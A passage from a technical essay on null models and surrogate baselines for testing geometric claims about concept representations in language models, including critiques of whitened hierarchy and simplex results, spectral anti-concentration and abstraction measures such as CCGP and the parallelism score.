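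| Reordered coordinates | Distances within each condition | The conditions have no matching coordinates |
| Maximum-entropy surrogates | Chosen covariances | Those covariances account for the result |
| Rotation within eigenvalue bands | The direction's share of each variance band | Any direction with the same variance profile would do as well |

Because the order is loose, a result can pass the test against one null but fail against another listed above it. *What topological and geometric structure do biological foundation models learn?*, a study of networks trained on biological data, handles this by computing the 95th percentile of each null and requiring the real result to exceed the highest of them.

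### Gaussian vectors and principal components

Isotropic surrogates need no data from the network. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, describe them as preserving nothing but scale.

To match the covariance, the researcher computes the mean m of the real activations and the eigenvectors eᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ of their covariance. A surrogate activation is then

x = m + Σᵢ √λᵢ zᵢ eᵢ,

with independent standard Gaussian zᵢ. The mean belongs in the surrogate when the claim is about points, such as how far apart concepts lie. It should go when the claim is about a direction, or every surrogate will lean towards the common offset. Eftekharizadeh drew the covariance-matched directions from a Gaussian with the covariance of the activations at the intervention site, then scaled them to unit length. The interventions could still differ in size, because erasing a direction removes however much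 of the activation lay along it.

Subtracting one surrogate from another also cancels the mean. Lee and Heimersheim recommend this in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024), after finding a flaw in an earlier baseline. They measured how much GPT-2's predictions change when an activation is pushed along a given direction. The earlier study had pushed each activation towards a random one, along the random activation minus the original. If the two are orthogonal and equally long, that direction has a cosine of −0.71 with the original activation, so the push removes part of the original. Lee and Heimersheim found that such pushes changed the predictions more than pushes along the difference between two unrelated draws. A steering vector doesn't normally contain the negative of the activation it modifies, so comparing it with a baseline that does makes its effect look too small.

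The null based on principal components is simpler. The researcher takes the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, gives each an independent Gaussian weight of equal variance, adds them up and scales the sum to unit length. The choice of k matters. The cosine between such a surrogate and the direction under test has a standard deviation of

(length of the unit direction's projection onto the k components) / √k,

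so a larger k usually makes the surrogates less like the real direction. Luo and colleagues used k = 8 for a steering vector in the model Qwen3-14B and measured a standard deviation of 0.338. The largest possible value for k = 8 is 0.354. The projection therefore had about 95% of the vector's length, which means that eight directions out of thousands held nearly the whole steering vector. A covariance-matched Gaussian would place more of its length outside those eight unless they also held nearly all the variance.

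### Directions rebuilt from real activations

Steering vectors often come from averaging the differences between paired prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, put unrelated activations through the same calculation:

v = (1/P) Σᵢ (aᵢ − aᵢ′),

scaled to unit length, where each aᵢ and aᵢ′ are activations from two randomly chosen texts. They averaged P = 30 differences, drew the texts from a sample of 10,000 five-token prompts, and made 40 directions in this way. If S is the covariance of one activation, v has covariance 2S/P before scaling, so the surrogates inherit the shape of S without anyone having to estimate it.

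Activation differences between random texts probably have a different covariance from those between concept pairs, because a pair such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" differs in one word, while two random texts differ in nearly everything. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim therefore slightly overstate the case when they argue that this baseline, which they call their most stringent, differs from a real concept direction only in lacking a shared concept.

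Sign randomisation avoids this by keeping the real pairs. If dᵢ is the difference for pair i, the surrogate is

v = (1/n) Σᵢ εᵢ dᵢ,

where each εᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. This keeps the prompts, their pairing and the averaging step, and randomises only which prompt in each pair counts as the positive example. The test is valid if the null hypothesis makes the two prompts in a pair exchangeable. If the positive prompts are always longer, for instance, a rejection could be due to length.

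The more closely a null follows the original construction, the more its surrogates can resemble the real direction. For the steering vector in Qwen3-14B, Luo and colleagues found that the cosines between the surrogates and the real vector had a standard deviation of 0.014 for isotropic surrogates, 0.34 for the principal components and 0.58 for sign-randomised differences. The vector's average effect was significant at the study's 1% threshold against the first two nulls, but not against the sign-randomised one.

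### Reordering the coordinates

Researchers use "shuffling the features" to mean two operations. One shuffles each coordinate's values across samples, independently of the other coordinates. This preserves each coordinate's distribution but removes the correlations between coordinates. Removing them can only raise the effective dimension, so chance cosines between centred surrogates are typically less spread out than in the real data. *What topological and geometric structure do biological foundation models learn?* includes this null and ranks it as the weakest of its controls.

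Researchers can also reorder the coordinates. *Flexible neural representations of abstract structural knowledge in the human entorhinal cortex* does this with recordings from animals that foraged in two arenas, to test whether cells that fire together in one arena also fire together in the other. The null shuffles the identities of the cells in the second arena, which keeps the correlations within that arena but assigns them to the wrong cells.

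*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* builds each surrogate by reordering the coordinates separately in each of its eight conditions. One of its statistics, the parallelism score, splits the conditions into two groups of four, pairs each condition in one group with one in the other, and measures whether the differences between paired conditions point the same way. The score uses the best of the 24 possible matchings, so it tends to be above zero even for unrelated conditions. The study recomputes the whole score for every surrogate, so the null includes the same upward bias.

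But separate reordering also gives each condition its own covariance. If all eight conditions vary mostly along the same few coordinates, they will vary along different ones after reordering. The real data could then score higher than the null simply because its conditions share high-variance directions, even if they have no consistent code for the variable of interest. This problem is probably worse when principal component analysis comes first, as it can in this study, because the first coordinate then has much more variance than the last.

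### Maximum-entropy surrogates

*Structure in neural population recordings* (Gamaleldin Elsayed and John Cunningham, 2017) addresses a similar problem in recordings from many neurons. A pattern across a population may look like a discovery when it follows from simpler facts, such as neurons changing their firing rates smoothly and many of them responding alike. Elsayed and Cunningham's method generates surrogate data that has these simpler features and is otherwise as random as possible.

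*Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* describes the calculation for data in a three-way table of time points, neurons and experimental conditions. The researcher subtracts the averages, then computes one covariance matrix across time points, one across neurons and one across conditions. The researcher then chooses the highest-entropy probability distribution whose expected means and covariances match these, which is the one that adds the fewest assumptions beyond those constraints.

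That distribution is Gaussian. Its components are products of one eigenvector from each of the three matrices, and they are independent, with variances

1 / (aᵢ + bⱼ + cₖ).

The constants a, b and c are set so that the variances add up to the eigenvalues of the three matrices. To make a surrogate, the researcher draws each component at random, multiplies it by its product of eigenvectors, sums the results and restores the averages.

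Elsayed and Cunningham applied the method to two published findings. Separate readouts of the stimulus and the decision in the prefrontal cortex were no stronger than the simpler features would produce. Rotating activity patterns in the motor cortex were stronger than in the surrogates, so smoothness and shared tuning could not explain them.

In a language model, token positions can replace time points, coordinates can replace neurons, and prompts can replace conditions. If the researcher constrains only the mean and the covariance across coordinates, the method reduces to drawing independent samples from the covariance-matched Gaussian. Adding the covariance across prompts preserves the similarity between prompts that share a template, and adding the covariance across positions preserves the similarity between neighbouring tokens. The auditory cortex study constrains the covariance across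 time first, then adds neurons, then conditions. If a result disappears when one of these covariances is added, that covariance is enough to explain it.

Surrogates that preserve the covariance across conditions are a poor null for claims about shape, because that covariance contains the dot product of every pair of conditions, and dot products determine distances and angles. If the conditions are ten concepts that form a simplex, surrogates with the same covariance across concepts will form roughly the same simplex, and the test will almost never reject the null. A test for a simplex should match the covariance across coordinates but not across concepts.

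The number of dimensions also affects the result. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* tested for rotations with 1,000 maximum-entropy surrogates. Rotations that were significant in the full neural population lost significance when the study kept only as many neurons as it had muscle signals. A negative result from a few principal components may therefore reflect low statistical power.

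### Rotating a direction within eigenvalue bands

The covariance-matched Gaussian keeps the covariance of the activations, but its surrogates need not resemble the direction under test in how much of their length lies in high-variance dimensions. A concept direction may lie almost entirely among the strongest components, while a typical surrogate has only half its squared length there. Eigenstrapping suggests a remedy. Koussis and colleagues rotate patterns of similar wavelength among themselves, and the counterpart for activations is to rotate components of similar variance:

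1. Compute the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the activations' covariance.
2. Write the direction as a weighted sum of the eigenvectors, v = Σᵢ cᵢ eᵢ.
3. Sort the eigenvectors into bands, for instance so that the largest eigenvalue in a band is at most twice the smallest.
4. In each band, replace the list of weights with a random list of the same length (the square root of the sum of squares). This is equivalent to a random rotation.
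5. Add the eigenvectors up again using the new weights.

The surrogate has exactly the same share of its squared length in every band as the real direction. With bands as narrow as in step 3, the variance of the activations along the surrogate is within a factor of two of the variance along the real direction. The two directions differ in where they point within each band.

This is an adaptation by analogy with no published benchmark for activations, so a researcher who uses it should first measure its false positive rate on directions that are unrelated by construction. The analogy is also imperfect, because a covariance matrix has no natural grouping of eigenvectors like the grouping of eigenmodes on a sphere. The largest few eigenvalues are often so far apart that each needs its own band, and the only possible change within a band of one is a sign flip. If 60% of a direction's squared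 length lies on one such eigenvector, every surrogate will have a cosine near 0.6 or −0.6 with the original. Koussis and colleagues criticised sign flips for this same weakness when applied to smooth brain maps.

To test whether two directions are aligned, the researcher randomly rotates one and keeps the other fixed. If the claim is about the shape formed by a set of concept vectors, the researcher randomly rotates each vector independently, because applying the same rotation to all of them would preserve the angles between them.

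### One cosine against four nulls

Suppose, as in an earlier example, that 13 of 4,096 eigenvectors share half the variance equally and the other 4,083 share the rest. Two concept directions each have 90% of their squared length in the 13 strong dimensions, and their cosine is 0.4. Holding the first direction fixed and replacing the second with surrogates gives these results:

| Surrogates for the second direction | Standard deviation of the cosine | Surrogates with a cosine of at least 0.4 in magnitude |
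|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 0.016 | Practically none |
| Covariance-matched Gaussian | 0.18 | About 2% |
| Inside the 13 leading components | 0.26 | About 13% |
| Rotated within the two bands | 0.25 | About 11% |

The alignment is significant at the 5% level against the isotropic and covariance-matched nulls, but not against the other two. The covariance-matched surrogates have about half their squared length in the strong dimensions, so they overlap less with the first direction. Band rotation keeps the full 90% of each surrogate's squared length in those dimensions. The strong band contributes 0.9/√13 = 0.25 to the standard deviation of the band-rotation null, and the weak band contributes almost nothing.

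The two directions are more alike than typical directions drawn from the activations, but no more alike than two directions that lie in the same 13 dimensions. The claim that both concepts are represented in the model's high-variance dimensions still holds, but the claim that the model represents them with a shared direction lacks support.

### Gaussian surrogates or resampled activations?

All the Gaussian nulls discard any structure beyond the mean and covariance, and real activations have a good deal of it. For example, activations from texts on the same subject form clusters, and a few tokens have extremely large activation values.

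A coordinate that is 0 for 99% of tokens and 10 for the remaining 1% has a standard deviation of about 1. Among resampled real activations, one in a hundred is still 10, but a Gaussian surrogate with the same mean and variance exceeds 5 only about once in two million draws. A statistic that depends on extreme values, such as the largest response to a direction, will therefore be much larger in the real data than in the Gaussian surrogates, even if the direction is unrelated to any concept.

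Averaging gradually removes this difference. Excess kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are, is 0 for a Gaussian and about 95 for this coordinate. Averaging the differences from P random pairs divides it by 2P, giving 1.6 with 30 pairs and 0.16 with 300, so the average is nearly Gaussian when P is large. Setting P to the number of pairs used to compute the real concept direction makes the tails comparable.

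Using Gaussian surrogates instead of real activations may make little difference for some statistics. Lee and Heimersheim found that moving GPT-2's activations along the difference between two real activations changed its predictions about as much as moving them along the difference between two Gaussian surrogates. They had suspected that the surrogates would be a poor baseline because real activations are probably more clustered. Their comparison used averages over about 2 million tokens, though, and they acknowledged that relying on the mean might oversimplify how the model responds.

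Resampling also has a drawback, because it preserves clusters that the researcher may want to test. *Context Is King* (2026) tested whether a model arranges concepts in an order imposed by the prompt. The test needed a null with the narrow cone of the real activations but without the imposed structure, which resampling the same concept vectors would have kept. Abrahao's comparison of clusters with those in covariance-matched Gaussian clouds is also appropriate, because resampled activations would have kept the real clusters.

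An intermediate option is to write each activation as the mean plus a score on every principal component, then shuffle each component's scores across samples independently. Scores on different components are already uncorrelated, so the covariance stays nearly the same, whereas shuffling the raw coordinates would destroy the correlations between them. Each component also keeps its full distribution, including any outliers. The shuffle removes clusters defined by a combination of several components, but a cluster that stands apart along a single component survives, so testing for that kind of cluster still requires the Gaussian null.

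## Do orthogonal concept hierarchies and simplices survive stricter baselines?

A language model takes the dot product of its final activation with each token's unembedding vector, and a larger dot product makes that token more probable as the next one. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, reported that the geometry of these vectors reflects the hierarchy of concepts. After whitening the vectors, which means transforming them so that their covariance is the identity, they found that the step from "animal" to "mammal" was orthogonal to the direction for "animal", and that categories such as mammal, bird and fish formed the corners of a simplex. Critics objected that whitening and high dimension can produce both patterns from meaningless data.

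### The causal inner product

A model's behaviour does not determine the angles between its unembedding vectors. If a researcher multiplies every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix and every final activation by the inverse of that matrix's transpose, the dot products between the two stay the same, and so do the model's predictions, but the cosines between unembedding vectors can change. Any claim about those cosines therefore needs a reason to prefer one version of the vectors.

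In earlier work, Park and two co-authors proposed the causal inner product. This is a way of measuring angles that makes two concept directions orthogonal whenever the concepts can vary freely of each other, as the language of a word and the sex of the person it refers to can. They estimate it by whitening:

g(y) = C^(−1/2) (γ(y) − m),

where γ(y) is the unembedding vector of token y, and m and C are the mean and covariance over the vocabulary.

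The argument for orthogonality starts from what a concept vector should do. Adding a vector ℓ to the final activation changes the log odds between tokens y₁ and y₀ by ℓ·(g(y₁) − g(y₀)). A good "animal" vector should make animal words more likely without favouring "dog" over "cat", so it must have the same dot product with every animal word. Park and colleagues set the dot product with all other words to zero, and scale the vector so that its dot product with animal words equals its own squared length. If "mammal" has such a vector too, then

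ℓ_animal · (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0.

By similar reasoning, the difference between "mammal" and "bird" is orthogonal to "animal". The simplex follows if we also assume that the model can raise the probability of one category without changing the relative odds of the others. Three category vectors then can't lie on one line, four can't lie in one plane, and so on. The corners of this simplex need not be equally far apart, unlike those of the regular simplex discussed earlier.

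Park and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma-2B, which has about 256,000 unembedding vectors with 2,048 coordinates each. They took 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words under broader terms. They estimated each category's vector with linear discriminant analysis, a method for finding a direction that separates the category's words from the rest while keeping their own projections close together. The cosine between "child minus parent" and "parent" was close to zero, as predicted, and results for Llama 3 8B were similar. Without whitening, the cosines were not close to zero.

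### Emotions, nonsense words and an untrained matrix

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025), Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the original code on three kinds of data that they thought should not show these patterns.

The first test used emotion words grouped under joy, sadness, anger and so on. Since joy and sadness are opposites, joy words were expected to have negative projections on the sadness direction, but the projections were scattered around zero. The second test used five nonsense categories of roughly a hundred words each, one of which included "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". These categories showed the same orthogonality and simplex as the animal categories. The third test replaced Gemma's unembedding matrix with an untrained one, and the animal categories still showed both properties.

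The emotion results are harder to interpret than the nonsense and untrained results because opposites often appear in similar contexts. For example, both "joy" and "sadness" are plausible after "she was overcome with". The original authors made this argument in correspondence with their critics. Park also pointed out in an online reply that the emotion plot had no joy vector. When he estimated one from the same word lists, its cosine with the sadness vector was 0.22. The two concept vectors are therefore not orthogonal, since 0.22 is about ten standard deviations from zero for isotropic vectors in 2,048 dimensions.

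### Bleggs and rubes

Golechha and colleagues explain the nonsense results with a small example. Suppose a vocabulary has six tokens, a to f, and the model has at least six dimensions. Whitening can then make the six token vectors exactly orthogonal, and we can scale each to length 1. We then call a, b and c "bleggs" and d, e and f "rubes". Among the bleggs, a is a "lant", b is a "nant" and c is a "blip".

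The blegg vector needs equal dot products with a, b and c, zero dot products with the rest, and a squared length equal to its dot product with each blegg. The only solution in the space of the six tokens is the average, and the same goes for the other categories:

- blegg = (a + b + c)/3
- rube = (d + e + f)/3
- lant = a
- nant = b

All the predicted relations hold exactly:

- blegg · (lant − blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0
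- blegg · (nant − lant) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0
- (rube − blegg) · (nant − lant) = 0.

The categories are arbitrary, since any other grouping of the six tokens would work as well. The average of N orthogonal unit vectors has squared length 1/N, and its dot product with the average of any subset of them is also 1/N, so "child minus parent" is always orthogonal to "parent". Subtracting the mean first, as Park and colleagues do, changes the pairwise cosines of the six vectors from 0 to −1/5, but the three relations still hold.

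Whitening makes Gemma's effective dimension equal to 2,048, which brings the typical cosine between two tokens down to about 1/√2,048, or 0.022. The tokens can't all be exactly orthogonal, because there are 125 times as many tokens as dimensions, but they are close enough that the blegg relations hold approximately for made-up categories. However, whitening controls only the average over all pairs of tokens. The cosine between "dog" and "cat" can still be much larger than 0.022, and a hierarchy of meanings could still exist in such exceptions.

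The plots could not reveal such exceptions, because they show the same words that the researchers used to compute the axes. Even 100 unrelated words would look like a distinct cluster when projected onto their own average, because each word makes up a hundredth of that average. If their whitened vectors behave like isotropic random vectors in 2,048 dimensions, then on a scale where the average is at 1, the 100 words are centred on 1 and the rest of the vocabulary is centred on 0, both with a standard deviation of √(100/2,048) = 0.22.

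A reader commenting on the post by Golechha and colleagues made much the same point, noting that mammal words are used to calculate the animal direction and so are bound to score highly on both the animal and mammal directions. The reader also found that the original code subtracts the component of "mammal" along "animal" before plotting it, which puts the two axes at right angles whatever the vectors are.

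### Why a simplex is hard to avoid

The second argument concerns convex hulls. The convex hull of a set of points is the region between them, such as a segment for two points or a filled triangle for three. A triangle has no volume in three-dimensional space, so a random point in that space will almost never lie inside it. Likewise, the hull of a few category vectors has no volume in 2,048 dimensions, so another random vector will almost certainly lie outside it. Golechha and colleagues note that a random vector is likely to fall inside the hull only when the number of categories is enormous.

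Under the looser definition of a simplex, three random points form a triangle unless they happen to lie on a line, and up to 2,049 random points in 2,048 dimensions form a simplex with probability 1. Nonsense categories would therefore pass the test too, so passing it is not evidence about how the model represents animals.

The size of the simplex is more informative than its existence. One reader repeated the experiment with tokens drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary and found that they also formed simplices, but these lay closer to the centre than the animal words. We would expect this if animal words share a component, because averaging preserves what vectors have in common, while the average of 100 unrelated vectors is only about a tenth as long as the vectors themselves. In reply, Park largely conceded the point about shape and said the contribution was to give concept vectors a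 magnitude, from which the polytopes follow.

### Which of the original results do the ablations reach?

Park agreed that the first version of the paper lacked baselines, and the team added several. One replaces the true parent with a randomly chosen category. Another shuffles the unembedding vectors among the tokens, which makes every category meaningless but keeps the words for "mammal" a subset of the words for "animal". The team ran this shuffle twice, once with all the words and once with a separate random 70% of the words for each category.

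The table compares the reported cosines for the real vectors with the values that the blegg calculation gives for meaningless categories.

| Words used | Parent | Real unembedding vectors | Meaningless categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | True | Close to 0 | 0 |
| All | Random | Far from 0 | −0.71 for categories of equal size |
| 70%, drawn separately | True | Close to 0 | About −0.2 |

The random-parent baseline would be far from zero even if no category meant anything, because subtracting an unrelated vector builds in a negative cosine, as in the flawed GPT-2 baseline described earlier. Even among bleggs and rubes, "lant minus rube" has a cosine of −0.5 with "rube". The calculation therefore suggests that the random-parent result is not evidence, as Park and colleagues take it to be, that the orthogonality is more than a by-product of high dimension.

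The 70% comparison does distinguish real categories from meaningless ones. Because the samples are drawn separately, the parent's sample contains only about 70% of the words in the child's sample. For unrelated words, this lowers the dot product between child and parent to 0.7 of the parent's squared length, and the cosine becomes negative. It is −0.24 if the child has half of the parent's words and −0.14 if it has a fifth. The shuffled vectors gave about −0.2, while the real ones stayed close to zero. Real animal words evidently share a component that appears in any large sample of them.

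That is good evidence for category vectors but weaker evidence that orthogonality is a separate fact. The estimation method is designed to find a direction along which all of a category's words have similar projections. If it finds one for "animal", mammal words will project about as far along it as other animal words do, so "mammal minus animal" will be nearly orthogonal to "animal".

The nonsense categories do not account for two other results. Park and colleagues fitted each category's vector to 70% of its words and projected the remaining 30% onto it. The projections of these held-out words averaged close to 1, while those of random words averaged close to 0. After shuffling, the average for held-out words also fell to about 0. A nonsense category, such as one containing toasters and penguins, should also fail this test. The vectors for sibling categories such as "mammal" and "bird" also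 had substantial cosine similarity, which disappeared after shuffling. Similarity between parent and child categories remained because they still had words in common.

These two results have a weakness similar to the template problem. The word lists include plurals and capitalised forms, so a random split can put "dog" in the training words and "Dogs" in the test words, while shuffling tokens one by one breaks up such pairs. Part of the gap between real and shuffled vectors may therefore come from variants of the same word. Keeping all forms of a word together in both the split and the shuffle would fix this. Similarity between "mammal" and "bird" is harder to explain this way, since the two categories share few words.

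An intervention test provides less additional evidence than it seems to. Adding the plant-to-animal direction to the final activation raised the log odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average, and changed the log odds of reptile words over mammal words by only −0.06. But each change in log odds is just the dot product between the direction and the difference of two unembedding vectors, and the direction was derived from the same words, so made-up categories would probably pass the test too.

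### A hierarchy from word counts

The WordNet structure that remains after these controls may come simply from word co-occurrence. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) observe that words close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. In their data, this tendency falls off roughly exponentially with the number of steps between two words. They prove that the principal components of vectors built from such co-occurrences alone split the hierarchy from coarse to fine. For a small tree of organisms, one component separates plants from animals, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees.

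To test this, they sampled trees of 15 words from WordNet and measured the overlap between the leading components of the theoretical vectors and those of Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors. If the components were random, the expected overlap of the first k would be k/15. The measured overlap was well above both k/15 and the overlap after shuffling the words. The result was similar with and without whitening, so whitening can't be creating the hierarchy.

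Nava and Wyart also reproduced the orthogonality result from their co-occurrence vectors, but they compared it only with shuffled parents, and meaningless categories beat that baseline too. At their fitted decay rate, the test barely distinguishes a hierarchy from unrelated words. If each category's vector is the average of its words in the organism tree, "bird minus animal" has a cosine of about −0.04 with "animal", and "bird minus plant" has a cosine of −0.56 with "plant". If seven unrelated words with orthogonal vectors replaced the organisms, the cosines would be 0 and −0.5. The order of the principal components is much better evidence of hierarchy.

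If Nava and Wyart are right, the geometry is real but does not require a mechanism dedicated to hierarchies. A label shuffle can't settle whether such a mechanism is needed. The relevant null model keeps the co-occurrences.

### Does it matter which directions the whitening rescales?

Whitening shrinks the high-variance directions of the unembedding vectors and stretches the low-variance ones. If the causal inner product captures something about meaning, it should matter which directions are shrunk and which are stretched. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, tested this by trying to transfer concept directions from one language to another in 17 models and four language pairs. They aligned the two languages after whitening, then repeated this using covariance matrices with the real eigenvalues but random eigenvectors.

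Whitening with the real covariance beat alignment without whitening in 50.3% of cases, and whitening with the same spectrum but random eigenvectors did so in 51.0% (p = 0.95 for the difference). The real eigenvectors had no advantage, but neither kind of whitening did better than chance, so there was no benefit for them to explain. This counts against one use of the causal inner product more than against the idea itself. The same matched-spectrum null would also suit the orthogonality result. If whitening with random eigenvectors gave parent–child cosines just as close to zero, that result would not depend on the real eigenvectors either.

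Some evidence suggests that whitening reveals meaningful structure. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) trained SAEs on unembedding vectors and found no coherent features without whitening. However, it bases this finding on a handful of example words and does not compare the results with those from fake covariance matrices.

Whitening can also produce spurious agreement between theory and data. Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026), in *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy*, re-examined a published claim that whitened image embeddings have lengths like those of Gaussian vectors. The earlier study reported a standard deviation of 3.94 for the lengths, close to a supposed theoretical value of 3.96, but it had computed the theoretical value from the measured mean length. Whitening a dataset with its own covariance fixes the average squared length at the number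 of dimensions, so the formula used returns the data's own standard deviation for any distribution. The correct value for a Gaussian in 768 dimensions is 0.71. Ahnouch and Elaachak also whitened Gaussian surrogates with the same covariance in the same way and got 0.65, which shows how far the real embeddings are from Gaussian.

### Spectral anti-concentration

The matched-spectrum test led Acharya and colleagues to examine where concept directions lie among the eigenvectors of the unembedding covariance. They computed 27 directions, such as male to female and country to capital, by averaging differences between final-layer activations for paired words. These directions had unusually little of their squared length along the high-variance eigenvectors, a pattern the researchers call anti-concentration.

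The score compares the cumulative share of the direction's squared length with the cumulative share of the variance, counting from the highest-variance eigenvector to the lowest. It is zero when the two shares rise together and negative when the direction is weighted towards low-variance eigenvectors. It averaged −0.28 over 17 models.

Zero is the wrong baseline for most purposes because isotropic random directions also score below it. They spread their squared length evenly over all the eigenvectors, while the variance is concentrated in a few. If 13 of 4,096 eigenvectors hold half the variance, as in the earlier example, a random direction scores about −0.25. In the Qwen models that Acharya and colleagues tested, random directions scored between −0.16 and −0.21. Linear probes in Qwen2.5-3B scored −0.185, with a reported p-value below 10⁻¹⁵, but random directions in the same model scored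 −0.175.

A second measure, which includes the random baseline, is how much of the variance the running total has covered when it reaches half of the direction's squared length. Concept directions exceeded random ones by 0.17 on average, and clearly in 14 of the 17 models. The gap was about zero in two Llama 3.2 models and negative in OLMoE. Anti-concentration beyond the isotropic level is therefore common but not universal. Some of it may come from subtracting paired words, which cancels any high-variance components the two words share.

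For unembedding vectors, Acharya and colleagues used a null that includes the subtraction. In each of four models, they computed the differences between 1,000 random pairs of tokens. These differences scored between −0.07 and −0.12 on average. Concept pairs scored between +0.05 and +0.10, so they favour the high-variance eigenvectors (p < 0.0001 in each model). However, random tokens include rare strings and word fragments, while the concept pairs are mostly ordinary words. Random pairs matched to the concept pairs for token frequency would be a stricter null, because other researchers have linked the high-variance directions to frequency.

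Acharya and colleagues suggest that models represent concepts away from the directions that carry grammar. In Gemma 2 2B, adding the high-variance part of a concept vector to the activations raised perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) by 4.8%, while adding the low-variance part raised it by 1.8%. Two Llama models showed the same asymmetry, but Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral 7B did not. The team also chose which steering strengths to highlight after seeing the results.

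The hierarchy result comes from unembedding vectors, so it doesn't automatically extend to activations. Park and colleagues' method applies only to the output layer and, as *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out, only to concepts that fit in a single token. A researcher looking for the same geometry in earlier layers can't assume that the unembedding covariance is the right one for whitening, and would need to apply the same transformation to the surrogates as to the real activations.

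## Do abstract, ordered and topological arrangements of concepts survive stricter baselines?

Park and colleagues looked for geometry in a model's output vectors. Three studies from 2026 instead looked inside the network for a code that carries over between situations, an order that a prompt imposes on familiar words, and loops and neighbourhoods among genes. The imposed order holds up best. The code has so far been tested only against a weak null, and fewer than 15 of 141 hypotheses about genes beat the strictest null.

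### A code that carries over to new conditions

*The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) introduced two measures of abstract geometry for neural recordings from monkeys. A monkey saw one of four images and had to release a button or keep holding it. From time to time the rules changed without warning, reversing the correct response to every image. Each set of rules is a context, so four images in two contexts make eight conditions.

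The first measure, cross-condition generalisation performance (CCGP), is the accuracy of a linear classifier on conditions left out of its training. To measure CCGP for context, the researcher trains the classifier on three conditions from each context, tests it on the remaining two, and averages over all 16 ways of choosing them. Ordinary decoding accuracy is measured on new trials from the same conditions used in training, which is a much easier test. In one part of the prefrontal cortex, a classifier decoded context with about 90% accuracy just after the image appeared, while CCGP was at chance.

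The second measure is the parallelism score. If v₁, …, v₄ are the differences between paired conditions from the two contexts, the score is

PS = max over the 24 pairings of (1/6) Σᵢ<ⱼ cos(vᵢ, vⱼ).

It is close to 1 if a change of context shifts the activity in the same direction whatever the image.

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* turned this task into text, with nonsense words instead of images, and gave it to 11 Llama and Qwen models. A model that infers the switch can reverse all its responses after a single error. CCGP for context averaged 0.666 in sessions where models did this and 0.576 in the others. The parallelism score averaged 0.549 and 0.468, respectively.

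### Is the null too easy to beat?

The null for both measures reorders the coordinates separately in each condition. Bernardi and colleagues had used a related null. They first standardised every neuron, which removes any shared offset. They then moved the centre of each condition to a random position, drawn from an isotropic Gaussian with the same total variance, and reordered the coordinates of the trials around it.

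Language model activations still contain the offset unless the researcher has run a principal component analysis first. The offset cancels when one real condition is subtracted from another, but not when the conditions have been reordered. If unrelated activations have an average cosine of 0.9, the reordered conditions are about three times as far apart as the real ones, and the directions between them consist mostly of scrambled offset.

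Losing the shared covariance matters more. Because the reordering puts large values in random places, the correlation between two surrogate directions with D coordinates has a standard deviation of 1/√(D − 1), however uneven the original activations were. For 4,096 coordinates this is 0.016, the same as under the isotropic null, whereas an effective dimension of 50 would give 0.14.

We estimate that the parallelism score for eight unrelated conditions with an effective dimension of 50 has a mean of about 0.04 and a standard deviation of about 0.06. The mean is above zero because the score uses the best of 24 pairings. The surrogates give a mean of about 0.004 and a standard deviation of about 0.006, so their null distribution is roughly ten times too narrow. The measured score of 0.549 is far above both means. Only a very low effective dimension would cast doubt on this result. With an effective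 dimension of 5, unrelated conditions would score very roughly 0.12 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.18. Averaging over many sessions doesn't remove this risk, since a model's high-variance directions may be much the same in every session.

For CCGP, the null is wrong in the opposite direction. Suppose a model represents only the word it has just read, not the context. If we hold out "baf" in the first context and "zir" in the second, the training data contain "baf" only in the second context and "zir" only in the first. The classifier learns these pairings and gets both test conditions wrong. This happens in 12 of the 16 splits. In the other four, both held-out conditions contain the same word and accuracy is 0.5. The average accuracy is 0.125, whereas the surrogates average about 0.5.

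So a context CCGP of 0.576 is stronger evidence than it appears, and values below 0.5 are not necessarily noise. In the lower layers of the untuned models, where word identity is already strong, context CCGP was 0.29. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* reports a value of 0.32 for a classifier trained on a person's own position and tested on the position of prey the person had not chosen. It attributes this value to a reversed axis. That study shuffled the class labels, which leaves the covariance of the activity intact.

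A stricter null for the parallelism score would also preserve the covariance. *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* describes a covariance-matched permutation test, which independently shuffles each neuron's activity across conditions. A similar problem motivated the paper. Earlier shuffles had ruled out high dimensionality as the cause of rotating activity patterns but could not separate two competing explanations.

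Beating any of these nulls would show that the models have a consistent code for context, but not that the code supports inference. The parallelism score in sessions without inference is about 85% of the score in sessions with it. This comparison partly reflects model size, but two training experiments avoid that problem by starting from the same models. Training on sequences from the task raised the share of sessions with inference from 16% to 76%, and the parallelism score from 0.481 to 0.638. Training only to make the coding directions parallel raised the share to 43%. The second result is more interesting, although the training groups activations by their true context and so also gives the model some information about the task.

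### Orders imposed by a prompt

*Context Is King* told models that the days of the week now follow a scrambled order, for example one starting with Wednesday and Monday, and that this order forms a closed ring. It then asked questions about each day and averaged the activations at the last token of the prompt for each day. After centring the seven averages, it computed the cosine distance for each of the 21 pairs of days and correlated the ranks of these distances with the number of steps between the days around the declared ring.

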